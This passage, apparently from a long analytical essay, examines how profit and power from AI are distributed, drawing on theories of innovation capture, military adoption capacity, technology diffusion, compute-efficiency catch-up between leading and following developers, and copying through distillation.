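The two developers have had very different financial results. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), but its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, according to media reports cited by Williams (2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). Its official accounts for the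 first half of the year show a loss of $80 billion, mostly from a non-cash change in the value of its convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The adjusted profit in the table, calculated by Tully (2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), leaves out that change and other non-cash items such as employees' shares.

Adding these revenues together would count some money more than once. When a business pays Anthropic, some of the money goes to a cloud company, which buys chips from Nvidia, which pays TSMC to make them. Chip sales also reflect how much companies expect people to use AI in later years. Some of Nvidia's current profit therefore comes from investors and lenders rather than AI users, and it could shrink quickly if those investors and lenders lost confidence.

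### Bottlenecks in AI

Teece's procedure explains much of this division. Rivals have generally been able to produce similar models before long, even though developers keep many of their best models on their own or rented machines. The basic design is also public. Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Because copying is fairly easy and the broad design is settled, profit should go to whoever controls the complementary assets. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis find that infrastructure companies captured all the value in AI from 2023 to 2025.

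Teece's assumption that generic assets are easy to get fits AI less well than the rest of his framework. Nvidia's chips are fairly generic, since any developer can use them, but they have been scarce. Under the better rule in his later paper, profit goes to the bottleneck, whatever it is, and the bottleneck can move. SemiAnalysis thinks this is happening in 2026, with developers capturing more of the value while Nvidia and TSMC have hardly raised their prices in response. The two companies may not want to push customers towards other suppliers. Anthropic's results support a shift, but OpenAI's so far do not.

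Distribution is another complementary asset. Many businesses already buy computing from Amazon or Microsoft and find it convenient to buy AI models there too. SemiAnalysis attributes a rise in Amazon's cloud margins in early 2026 mainly to customers' spending on Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI used to receive only 20 per cent of the revenue when Microsoft hosted and sold its models. After the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI received none. Microsoft had, however, paid for its position by investing in OpenAI.

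Less is known about application companies, which build products such as legal or medical software on other companies' models. Catalyst estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together take more than half of all AI revenue, so application companies share the rest with other sellers. The framework suggests that an application company will do best if it has something the model's developer would struggle to reproduce, such as hospital records or long relationships with customers, because the developer can copy a good idea for using the model.

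Unlike Pilkington, developers can sell hosted access directly to customers in almost every industry without building a factory for each one. This might let them keep more than the inventors of earlier general-purpose technologies did, if rivals don't force prices down.

### Why profit is not political power

A small share of a very large surplus can still be a fortune. Nordhaus estimated how much the computing and communications boom of the late 1990s should have added to the value of companies in those industries. If they could keep 7 per cent of the social gains, their value should have risen by about $410 billion. It actually rose by close to $5.8 trillion, which would have been justified only if they kept an implausibly large share. He concluded that investors had been far too optimistic, but $410 billion would still have made many of the owners extremely rich. Similarly, if AI eventually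 produced gains worth $50 trillion in today's money, innovators who kept 2.2 per cent would receive $1.1 trillion.

Consumers receive the other 98 per cent of the surplus but may not gain political influence from it. Each gets a modest benefit and has little reason to organise, whereas a few large owners can coordinate easily. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about interest groups in 1965. It implies that the owners may have more political influence than their small share of the surplus suggests.

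But money gives its owner power over other people only when the owner spends it on something that changes their decisions, such as election campaigns, lobbying, newspapers or jobs for former officials. Krupp, for example, helped finance the Navy League. Opponents can spend money too, and officials can take it and still do as they like. Much of the profit also goes to people with no common political aim. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in a single quarter through dividends and share buybacks, and most of them will never act together. A founder who owns a large part of a company is in a much better position to use its wealth politically.

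Governments can also limit what a rich company does with its inventions. In 1956 AT&T, then one of the largest companies in the world, settled an antitrust case with the American government by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly free of charge. A second case ended with its break-up in 1984.

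## The organisation and skills needed to use a new technology

An organisation can own all the factories and equipment an invention needs and still use it badly, because using it well may also take new training, careers and leaders. The usual example is the Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best battleship navy in the world, and it expected the carrier's planes mainly to act as spotters for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield whose planes could attack ships and bases far beyond the range of any gun. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) warns that the United States could repeat the British mistake with AI if it takes its military lead for granted.

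Part of the British problem was administrative. From 1918 the new Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. The navy did see some of the carrier's potential, and in November 1940 planes from a single British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in the harbour at Taranto. Thirteen months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers and about 350 planes. By then both navies could attack a fleet in harbour from carriers, but Japan could do it on a much larger scale.

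### Money and organisational capital

Horowitz explains such cases with adoption-capacity theory. Adoption capacity is the money and organisational flexibility an actor needs to put an innovation to use. He defines an innovation as a major change in how armed forces fight, such as carrier warfare, not just a new piece of equipment. Once one state has demonstrated an innovation, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, others can copy it, try to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

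Under the theory, innovations differ in two requirements. *Financial intensity* is mainly the cost per unit, and it is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. *Organisational capital* is an organisation's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz estimates it from how broadly the organisation defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. For armed forces, age is counted from the country's last change of regime or last defeat in a major war.

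A state that tries to adopt an innovation should succeed if it meets both conditions:

state's money ≥ money the innovation requires

state's organisational capital ≥ organisational capital the innovation requires

A surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of the other, so the theory predicts different winners for different combinations.

| Money required | Organisational change required | Likely result | Horowitz's case |
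|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few adopt, and the first to succeed keeps its lead for a long time | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states adopt and widen their lead over the rest | Nuclear weapons |
| Medium | Medium | Several major powers adopt after a delay | Battleships |
| Low | High | New, flexible groups gain on established ones | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Almost anyone can adopt, so being first brings little advantage | None |

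Orwell's rule about cheap and expensive weapons covers only their cost, not the organisational changes needed to use them. Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, argues that innovations that demand large changes in recruitment, training and doctrine can handicap the wealthiest states and favour smaller, more nimble actors.

### Carriers, dreadnoughts and bombs

The hardest part of carrier warfare is coordination. A crew has to run the ship, launch and recover planes, and work with the rest of the fleet at the same time. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master this and failed. By 2018 the Chinese navy had spent two decades on it and was only beginning to become competent. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* reports that most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The Yale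 review objects that Horowitz sets the standard for successful adoption so high that France's carrier seems to fall short, even though it launches its planes by catapult as American carriers do.

An innovation can hurt its inventor even when the inventor uses it well, as the battleship case shows. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and turbine engines that made it faster. It made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than anyone. Germany, a newer naval power, had no large old fleet to abandon or rebuild, and though it was behind at first, it gained on Britain. Holding the design back would probably not have helped Britain, because the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships. Britain went on to outbuild Germany because it had more shipyards and was willing to pay.

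Even a crude nuclear weapon is enormously powerful, and a state can spread the cost of developing one over time. The theory predicts that more states will be able to afford the bomb as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience. It is worse at predicting which states will want it. North Korea built one despite being poor, while South Korea gave up its programme when it had American protection. The Yale reviewer sees this as a general weakness, because a government that feels threatened enough can raise its military spending severalfold, and the theory does not explain when one will.

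Suicide bombing is almost the reverse of the nuclear case. It costs little, but a terrorist group has to change whom it recruits, how it trains them and which members have prestige. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) finds that groups with a long record of other methods were slow to adopt it or never did. Its main examples are the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country. Al-Qaeda, which had little operational history, did adopt it. In the 1990s it sent some commanders to learn from the Lebanese group Hezbollah, despite the groups' theological differences. Al-Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but it needed tacit knowledge that it could get only from people with experience.

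### Does age make an organisation rigid?

Horowitz's statistical evidence on suicide bombing comes from 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which adopted the tactic. He used a group's age to measure its flexibility. The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the data in *The spread of military innovations* (Gilli and Gilli, 2014) and concluded that the case does not support his theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli answered him point by point in *Authors' Response* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015).

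Their simplest objection concerns arithmetic. Horowitz calculated age as:

age = 2006 − year of founding

A group that lasted a single year therefore has an age of 23 if it was founded in 1983 but 1 if it was founded in 2005, though it had no time to become bureaucratic in either case. The measure records how recently a group was founded, and recent groups may have adopted suicide bombing because of the attacks of 11 September 2001 rather than because they lacked bureaucracy. Of the 41 adopters, 18 were founded after the attacks, which may have inspired people to form groups to carry out suicide bombings.

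Horowitz defended the measure by arguing that the theory is about when a group was founded relative to an innovation's debut, so its core prediction is that groups founded before 1981 should adopt less often than those founded later. He also tried another measure of age and left out groups that had disappeared before 1987, when the tactic was still rare. The Gillis replied that this changes the theory. A group that existed from 1977 to 1987 saw very few suicide attacks, whereas one that existed from 1987 to 1997 saw several campaigns it could imitate. If the second group was more likely to adopt the tactic, the reason might be the examples it had seen rather than its flexibility.

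The two sides also disagree about what to measure instead. The Gillis prefer size because Clayton Christensen, the business scholar whose terms Horowitz uses, wrote about the difficulties of large firms and gave examples of old firms that adapted and young ones that did not. Horowitz calls size irrelevant to his theory and says he drew on a wider literature, including Rebecca Henderson's work on makers of chip-printing equipment. But Henderson wrote about "large established firms", and a footnote in Horowitz's 2010 article suggests that size might matter if someone could collect the data.

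Another problem is that a group may not want to adopt a tactic. The Gillis argue that suicide bombing appeals most to groups whose enemies are hard to attack in other ways, and they measured this difficulty by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. When they included this measure, a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions of their analysis. Horowitz objects that most bombers attack fixed targets such as police stations, not tanks. The Gillis answer that an army with more armoured vehicles also uses them to guard its buildings, which is plausible but indirect.

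The criticism of the age measure seems right, and Horowitz's new tests do not remove the problem. But this doesn't show that organisations have no trouble changing. A statistically insignificant result can mean that the data are too weak to show an effect, and the Gillis themselves have found that organisational difficulties slow the spread of military drones. The Yale review raises the more basic worry that, if nobody can measure organisational capital beforehand, researchers may infer from an organisation's success that it had enough.

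### Why advanced weapons are harder to copy

The Gillis also disagree with Horowitz about imitation. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying a leading power's weapons has become much harder since the late nineteenth century, because weapons have become exponentially more complex. Germany matched the *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has struggled to build jet fighters as good as America's, even with globalised supply chains and cyber-espionage. The paper challenges many scholars' assumption that a rising power can catch up cheaply by copying what the leader spent years inventing.

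Service dates give a rough comparison of how long rivals took to field similar weapons. Germany's first dreadnought joined the fleet in 1909, three years after Britain's. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's nearest equivalent, the J-20, followed twelve years later, in 2017, initially with Russian-designed engines.

Stolen plans are less useful for a complex weapon because very small flaws can make it fail. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis explain that a modern aircraft needs years of testing and refinement, and that minor imperfections can lead to general failure or make it visible to enemy radar. Suppose every critical part works 99.99 per cent of the time and the failure of any one of them disables the weapon. With 100 such parts the weapon works 99 per cent of the time (0.9999^100), but with 10,000 it works only 37 per cent of the time (0.9999^10,000).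 Designers add backups to avoid this, and knowing how to work out where to put them is part of what a thief does not get from a drawing.

*Why China has not Caught up yet* argues that the increase in complexity has offset the help that imitators get from globalisation and better communications. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the article in *Correspondence*, in the journal that had published it. The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of every other country, an objection that the Gillis take up in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), published in The Diplomat. If imitation were nearly impossible, China should not have overtaken Russia and the European powers. Adoption-capacity theory suggests another limit to the argument, which is that a state that cannot copy a weapon can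 still counter it. Most navies have done this with the carrier, and China has invested heavily in missiles that threaten American carriers and airbases.

Events since then have favoured the critics, though not completely. By most outside estimates China has built at least 300 J-20s, more than the number of F-22s ever built, and it now fits them with Chinese engines. It has introduced another stealth fighter, the J-35. In November 2025 it commissioned the *Fujian*, a carrier with electromagnetic catapults, which previously only the newest American carriers had. In May 2025 a Chinese-made J-10 flown by Pakistan shot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales, according to American officials who spoke to Reuters. But outsiders do not know how well the J-20 evades radar, the United States and its allies fly more than a thousand F-35s, and the *Fujian*'s crew has never fought. The Gillis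 were probably right that copying such weapons takes a long time and that espionage cannot replace experience. They were too pessimistic if they meant that a large industrial country could not catch up in a couple of decades.

### Power from widespread use

Countries also need organisation and skills to turn an invention into economic strength. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the decisive inventions are general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity across many industries. He argues that the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy fastest gains the most, whoever invented it. Ding rejects the conventional theory that a country becomes a leading power by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, or "leading sectors", and collecting near-monopoly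 profits from them.

If leading sectors matter most, the country that innovates first should gain its advantage early and from a few industries, whereas if Ding is right, the advantage should come late and from a broad range of industries. Electricity illustrates why it would come late. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only about half by 1920. Factory owners often began by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor and keeping the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which required new buildings and people who knew how to design them.

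Ding tests his theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because it mechanised many industries rather than dominating one. Its trade associations and mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, trained many people to install and adapt machines. In the second, Germany had the best chemists and led the chemical industry, but productivity rose faster in the United States, where machine tools and interchangeable parts spread from one industry to another. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics during the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it did not because computers spread faster through the American economy, helped by university degrees in computer science.

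The common factor is what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce many ordinary engineers. A few brilliant inventors can create a technology, but thousands of companies can adopt it only if each finds someone who can make it work there. The Prussian army had a similar advantage in the mid-nineteenth century. All the European powers gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together.

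*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable on the book, published in Asia Policy in October 2025. The contributors mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to invention. Daniel Drezner mainly objects that the theory explains the past better than it guides anyone now, because governments cannot be sure which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose and the benefits take decades to arrive, longer than politicians can wait. Ding replies that researchers have found ways to spot such technologies early, for example by counting how many different fields mention them in patents. He adds that his job was to find the answer and that acting on it is up to policymakers.

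Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which institutions work, rather than identify them from their results. Their objection resembles the charge of circularity against Horowitz. Ding concedes that he does not specify them, because the institutions changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees while their function stayed the same. Wei and Solingen also observe that governments sometimes block a technology on purpose, as the Trump administration has done with renewable energy. The historian Victor Seow asks how states decide that a technology has spread successfully, and warns that systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice.

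David Kang argues instead that Japan failed to catch up because it was too small. He puts the American population in the 1990s at 350 million, nearly three times Japan's. It was actually about 250 million in 1990, so Ding's estimate that Japan had about half as many people as America is closer. Even so, Japan would have needed twice America's output per person to equal its total output, while China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter. Ding answers that a larger population also costs a state more in welfare and internal security, so power depends on efficiency as well as size. By his figures, Japan reached 71 per cent of American GDP in the early 1990s, more than China's 65 per cent today.

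Kang and Ding are partly explaining different outcomes. Faster diffusion can explain why American productivity grew, and population can explain why Japan's total output was unlikely to overtake America's even if Japanese productivity had kept pace. The Japanese case therefore cannot settle whether diffusion decides which country is most powerful. Germany is a better test because it had stronger science than the United States and still fell behind, although the United States also had a larger population and much more land.

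Drezner's objection that Ding's book leaves out politics is the most important one for understanding who gains power from technology. Machine tools made the United States richer, but they did not determine which Americans would own the factories or run the government. Ding acknowledges a related difficulty, much like the one Olson described, which is that the winners from diffusion are many and scattered, unlike the few obvious winners from a leading industry.

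### The quick and the strong

In *The Quick vs. the Strong* (2017), the American security expert Bruce Schneier describes a contest within societies that depends on the same delay. He argues that people with little power, such as dissidents, hackers and criminals, are often the first to benefit from a new technology because they can change their habits quickly. Governments and large companies adopt it more slowly but gain more in the end, because they have more power to magnify. His main example is the internet, which at first helped people organise and get round censorship, and which governments later used for surveillance and propaganda. In 2017 he thought the trend favoured the strong, partly because a few companies controlled much of the infrastructure.

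Suppose a government is a hundred times as strong as a dissident group, and a new technology triples the strength of anyone who uses it fully. If the dissidents adopt it first, the ratio falls from 100 to 1 to about 33 to 1. If the government then catches up, the ratio returns to 100 to 1, so the dissidents' gain is temporary unless they achieve something permanent before then. The government ends up relatively stronger than before only if the technology multiplies its strength by more than the dissidents', which could happen if, for instance, surveillance works better with a whole country's records.

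Schneier's essay is a commentary on a novel and offers examples rather than measurements. The drone war in Myanmar fits his pattern, since the resistance adopted drones first and the army caught up. But he seems to assume that the strong will eventually catch up, and Horowitz's theory explains when they may not. A government can buy drones within months, but it might need years to promote the officers who know how to use them, and longer if those officers threaten the careers of the people in charge.

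### How quickly organisations are adopting AI

Companies have taken up AI quickly by historical standards, but most of them use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI*, published in February 2026 by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. More than 80 per cent of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

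The US Census Bureau's survey found a much lower figure, with about 18 per cent of American firms using AI around the start of 2026, compared with under 4 per cent in autumn 2023, though the bureau had broadened its question in the meantime. The survey counts a two-person shop and a bank as one firm each, so its figure mostly describes small businesses. Both surveys found that many firms have not yet reorganised their work around AI. This looks like the early years of electric motors, when factories bought motors but kept the old belts that carried power to their machines.

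In the executives' survey, younger and more productive firms were especially likely to use AI. Horowitz's theory would predict this for young firms, but the finding has the same weakness as his evidence on terrorist groups. Young firms may use AI more because they are in industries where it is more useful, such as software.

Differences between countries support Ding's distinction between invention and use. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore had used AI in the second half of 2025. The United States, which produces many of the leading models, ranked twenty-fourth with 28 per cent. The estimate relies heavily on data from Microsoft products, and a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user. The US ranking does not contradict Ding's view that the country is well placed to spread AI through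 its economy, which depends on how companies use it. Small countries can also have high rates of use without becoming great powers.

Armed forces are the best test of Horowitz's theory because he made predictions about them. In 2018 he expected military AI to spread quickly if it was close to commercial AI, and slowly if it needed specialised military research or very expensive computing. He also distinguished uses that improve an existing job from uses that disrupt the organisation. Project Maven, which later became a targeting system, began as software to analyse drone video. It was easy to accept at first because it threatened no high-status job. Large swarms of cheap drones would challenge an air force run by fighter pilots. He cites the X-47B, an experimental drone that could operate from aircraft carriers, taking off and landing by itself, which the American military declined to develop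 further.

The American evidence fits that distinction fairly well. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a chatbot service based on commercial models to its roughly three million personnel, and more than a million had used it within about two months. In January 2026 its leaders ordered that new models reach users within 30 days of public release. Even this simple use came three years after the launch of ChatGPT, although parts of the armed forces had experimented earlier. Chatbots help officers with their existing work, so their adoption is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon would give up crewed aircraft for swarms. Ukraine went further and created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024. It was fighting for survival and had far fewer expensive aircraft to protect, much as the American and Japanese navies had fewer commitments to the battleship.

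AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, might shorten the delay. In Ding's theory, companies adopt a technology slowly because they lack people with the right skills. An agent can supply some of those skills. For example, a firm without programmers can ask an agent to connect its old databases or rewrite its software. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility in the roundtable, asking whether AI differs from earlier technologies because its own replication could drive its spread. An improved model also reaches every customer with hosted access on the same day, whereas an improved motor had to be delivered to each factory.

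Spending suggests that companies are using agents more heavily. Anthropic's revenue, most of which comes from businesses that pay by usage, rose by about 45 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026. These customers have a reason to stop using a service if they get nothing from it. But the revenue figure combines new customers, heavier use and changes in price, and it does not measure how much more those customers produce.

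METR's experiments with programmers provide more direct evidence. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, developers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI. The range of uncertainty included no effect, but METR thought the true gain was probably larger because some developers refused to do certain tasks without AI. The change took about a year rather than decades, but we cannot tell how much of it came from better tools and how much from the developers' additional practice.

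Agents are unusually easy to adopt in software development because the work is already on a computer, tests can check much of it automatically, and programmers tend to like new tools. An agent in a hospital or a tax office needs access to confidential records, and someone has to take responsibility for its mistakes. It can draft a plan for reorganising a department, but the head of that department still has to agree to it. Agents therefore do much more to reduce the skills shortage in Ding's theory than the resistance to change in Horowitz's. The delay between invention and first use has become very short, but the delay before an organisation changes how it works is probably shrinking more slowly.

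AI developers have the shortest delay. They can use a model before they sell it, their staff understand it, and they have few older ways of working to protect. This partly explains the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Unlike the Royal Navy, which invented the carrier but left others to discover its best use, AI companies are among the heaviest users of what they invent, at least for writing software and doing research.

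## How AI capabilities spread from leaders to followers

AI developers can use a new model before anyone else, but the head start lasts only until others have one as good. They catch up partly because matching an old model gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a short formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

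Here i is the money a developer spends on compute for training. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts that money into a number of computing operations, and it rises as chipmakers improve their chips. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance p, such as accuracy on a test, and it rises as researchers find better algorithms. The price performance of chips used in machine learning doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Training a model to label 93 per cent of the pictures in a standard collection correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

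### The access effect and the performance effect

Because both functions improve over time, a given budget buys more performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the *performance effect*, and it helps the leader as well as the followers. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls. This is the *access effect*, and it lets poorer developers do what only rich ones could do before.

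Suppose a leader spends $1 billion to train a model and a follower has $10 million. The follower has to wait until the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of 100. If the compute required falls sixfold a year and nothing else changes, the wait is:

t = ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years

By then, if the leader still spends $1 billion, its newest model has 100 times the *effective compute* of the old one, meaning the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. The follower therefore stays 2.6 years behind as long as neither budget changes. If the price performance of chips also doubles every two years, the lag falls to about 2.2 years. If the leader triples its spending every year, then after 2.6 years it spends about $17 billion on a model, and its lead in effective compute has grown from 100 times to almost 1,700 times.

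Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others have. They also keep some of their best algorithms secret, and a few design their own chips. Pilz and colleagues expect them to stay ahead as long as extra performance remains useful. Sometimes it stops being useful. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and further improvement has been worth very little since. When leaders reach a ceiling like that, the access effect continues and followers catch up.

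Even then, a leader may keep its customers, for instance because it has built its model into products they already use. A small lead can also matter a lot in direct competition. A trading firm whose software is slightly faster than everyone else's can take most of the profit from a price difference, and a lawyer needs only a better argument than the opposing lawyer's.

### Whether small budgets catch up

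The example measures the gap in compute, but the gap in what the models can do may behave differently. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it eventually closes. They compare a leader whose spending grows exponentially with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on each model forever. Their measure is *loss*, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Loss falls as compute C rises, but with diminishing returns:

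L(C) = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware gets 1.4 times as cost-effective each year (g_h), that algorithms get 2.8 times as efficient (g_a), and that the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 (g_i). Both developers share the first two improvements. If both start with compute C₀, and A and α stand for the 1070 and the 0.155, the gap in loss after t years is:

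gap = A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^−α − A[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C₀]^−α

The difference between the two terms grows at first, then shrinks towards zero as both terms do. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, falls to about 0.09 after ten years and is close to 0.01 after twenty. By the twentieth year the leader would have to spend over $100 trillion on a single model, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, so its spending growth would have to slow long before then. The timing depends heavily on α. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap takes about a decade to peak.

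People who only want to run a model, rather than train one, should catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, and that a model ten times as large is trained with about a hundred times as much compute. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, models in a fixed price range drew much closer to the best models overall. Models with a fixed number of parameters, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, stayed just as far behind or fell further behind.

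The argument is strongest for models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, because that text contains a limited amount to learn. Developers now also train models by trial and error and on data that other models generate, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for these methods. They also warn that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, arithmetic makes up very little of the text on the internet, so two models can have nearly the same loss even if only one of them can do arithmetic.

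### Bounded and unbounded measures

Three of the same researchers helped write a follow-up that makes the conclusion conditional. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider any measure P that never falls as compute increases. They give the follower's effective compute a growth factor of a per year and the leader's a larger factor b, and call the measure "meek" if the gap disappears in the long run for every such pair:

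P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0

A performance measure is called "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually closes, and "mighty" otherwise. Any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score on a test, is meek because both developers eventually get close to the limit. For a measure P that has no limit and grows reasonably smoothly with compute C, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log(log C).

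That condition is very hard to meet. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap is t × log(b/a), which grows every year. If performance rises with log(log C), where C is compute, the gap is constant, but performance barely improves. A million-fold increase in compute, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, raises log(log C) only from 3.8 to 4.1. The follower therefore stays permanently behind on almost any unbounded measure that people would notice improving.

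The difficulty is that the same ability often has measures of both kinds.

| Ability | Bounded measure, on which the gap closes | Unbounded measure, on which it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a game | Share of games won against a fixed opponent | Playing strength relative to that opponent |
| Answering questions | Percentage correct | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) |
| Doing long tasks | Chance of finishing a task of a given length | Length of task the model finishes half the time |

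Suppose two models carry out tasks with many steps, where one mistake ruins the task. The leader makes a mistake on 0.1 per cent of steps and the follower on 1 per cent. Their success rates on a single step, 99.9 and 99 per cent, look almost equal, but the leader has an even chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps, and the follower one of only about 69. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, the gap on a single step shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, while the gap in the task length they have an even chance of finishing grows from about 620 steps to about 6,200. The choice of model therefore matters little to someone who checks the work after every step, but a great deal to someone who wants to leave the model alone for a week.

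Fogelson and colleagues applied this to METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. Under their assumed growth rates, a developer on a fixed budget makes the same progress as the leader at about 55 per cent of the speed, so its delay grows by a little over five months each year. On a four-minute task, the delay soon stops mattering because both developers' models almost always succeed.

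The theorems describe the very long run, and a gap can widen for years before it closes. They also assume that some progress in algorithms and hardware reaches everyone. If leaders kept more of this progress secret, followers would catch up more slowly, but they would still catch up on bounded measures unless the shared progress stopped completely.

### Which kind of measure fits power

Military advantage is usually relative. An air force needs to beat the one it is fighting, so its ability to beat an older, weaker enemy is a poor measure of its advantage. In many board games, AI players' strength grows as a power of their training compute, and a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If strength rose with the square root of effective compute, a leader with 100 times the follower's compute would win about 91 per cent of games against it.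 With the 1,700-fold lead in the earlier example, it would win about 98 per cent. Yet both players would beat a much weaker fixed opponent almost every time, so they would seem to have converged if measured only against that opponent.

Contests between an attacker's software and a defender's, such as hacking or jamming drones, are probably more like a board game than a test with a maximum score. But the side with the better software can still lose a war for lack of soldiers or ammunition, and two well-matched programs may draw, as strong chess engines often do.

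Other kinds of military power depend on crossing a threshold. A state that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities can deter an invasion even if the enemy has a hundred times as many warheads. If some AI capability worked like this, a follower several years behind could deny the leader an easy victory, even if it couldn't win itself. Fogelson and colleagues argue similarly that export controls on AI chips can preserve a lasting lead only where there is no limit to how much performance helps, and that elsewhere the controls only delay followers.

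A government's power over its own people probably depends more on whether its AI is good enough for the task than on whether it matches the best available. Once software can read every message in a country and pick out the organisers of a protest, much better software adds little. A government far behind the leading developers could therefore get most of what it needs, as poor states did when older weapons became cheap. Relative capability matters more in elections, since a party gains from more persuasive software only if its opponents' software is worse.

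### How followers copy

Besides waiting for training to get cheaper, followers can copy the leaders. The cheapest way is to read what the leaders publish, but they have been publishing less. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in detail, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this information about GPT-4.

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, even if their old employer has not published it. But researchers also move from followers to leaders, and the richest companies pay best. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

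Outsiders can also work out how a leader did something, and knowing that it can be done encourages them to try. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors had their own reasoning models within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of a speculative estimate for o1.

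Training on a rival's outputs may help followers most. In this method, called distillation, the follower asks the rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation needs relatively little data. Researchers have passed on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens.

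Small models can't learn everything from larger ones, however. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. R1 scored 97 per cent on a mathematics test and the smallest version scored 84 per cent, but on a set of graduate-level science questions the scores were 72 and 34 per cent. A leader can also withhold its best model so that rivals can't train on its outputs, and followers still have to do a good deal of trial-and-error training of their own.

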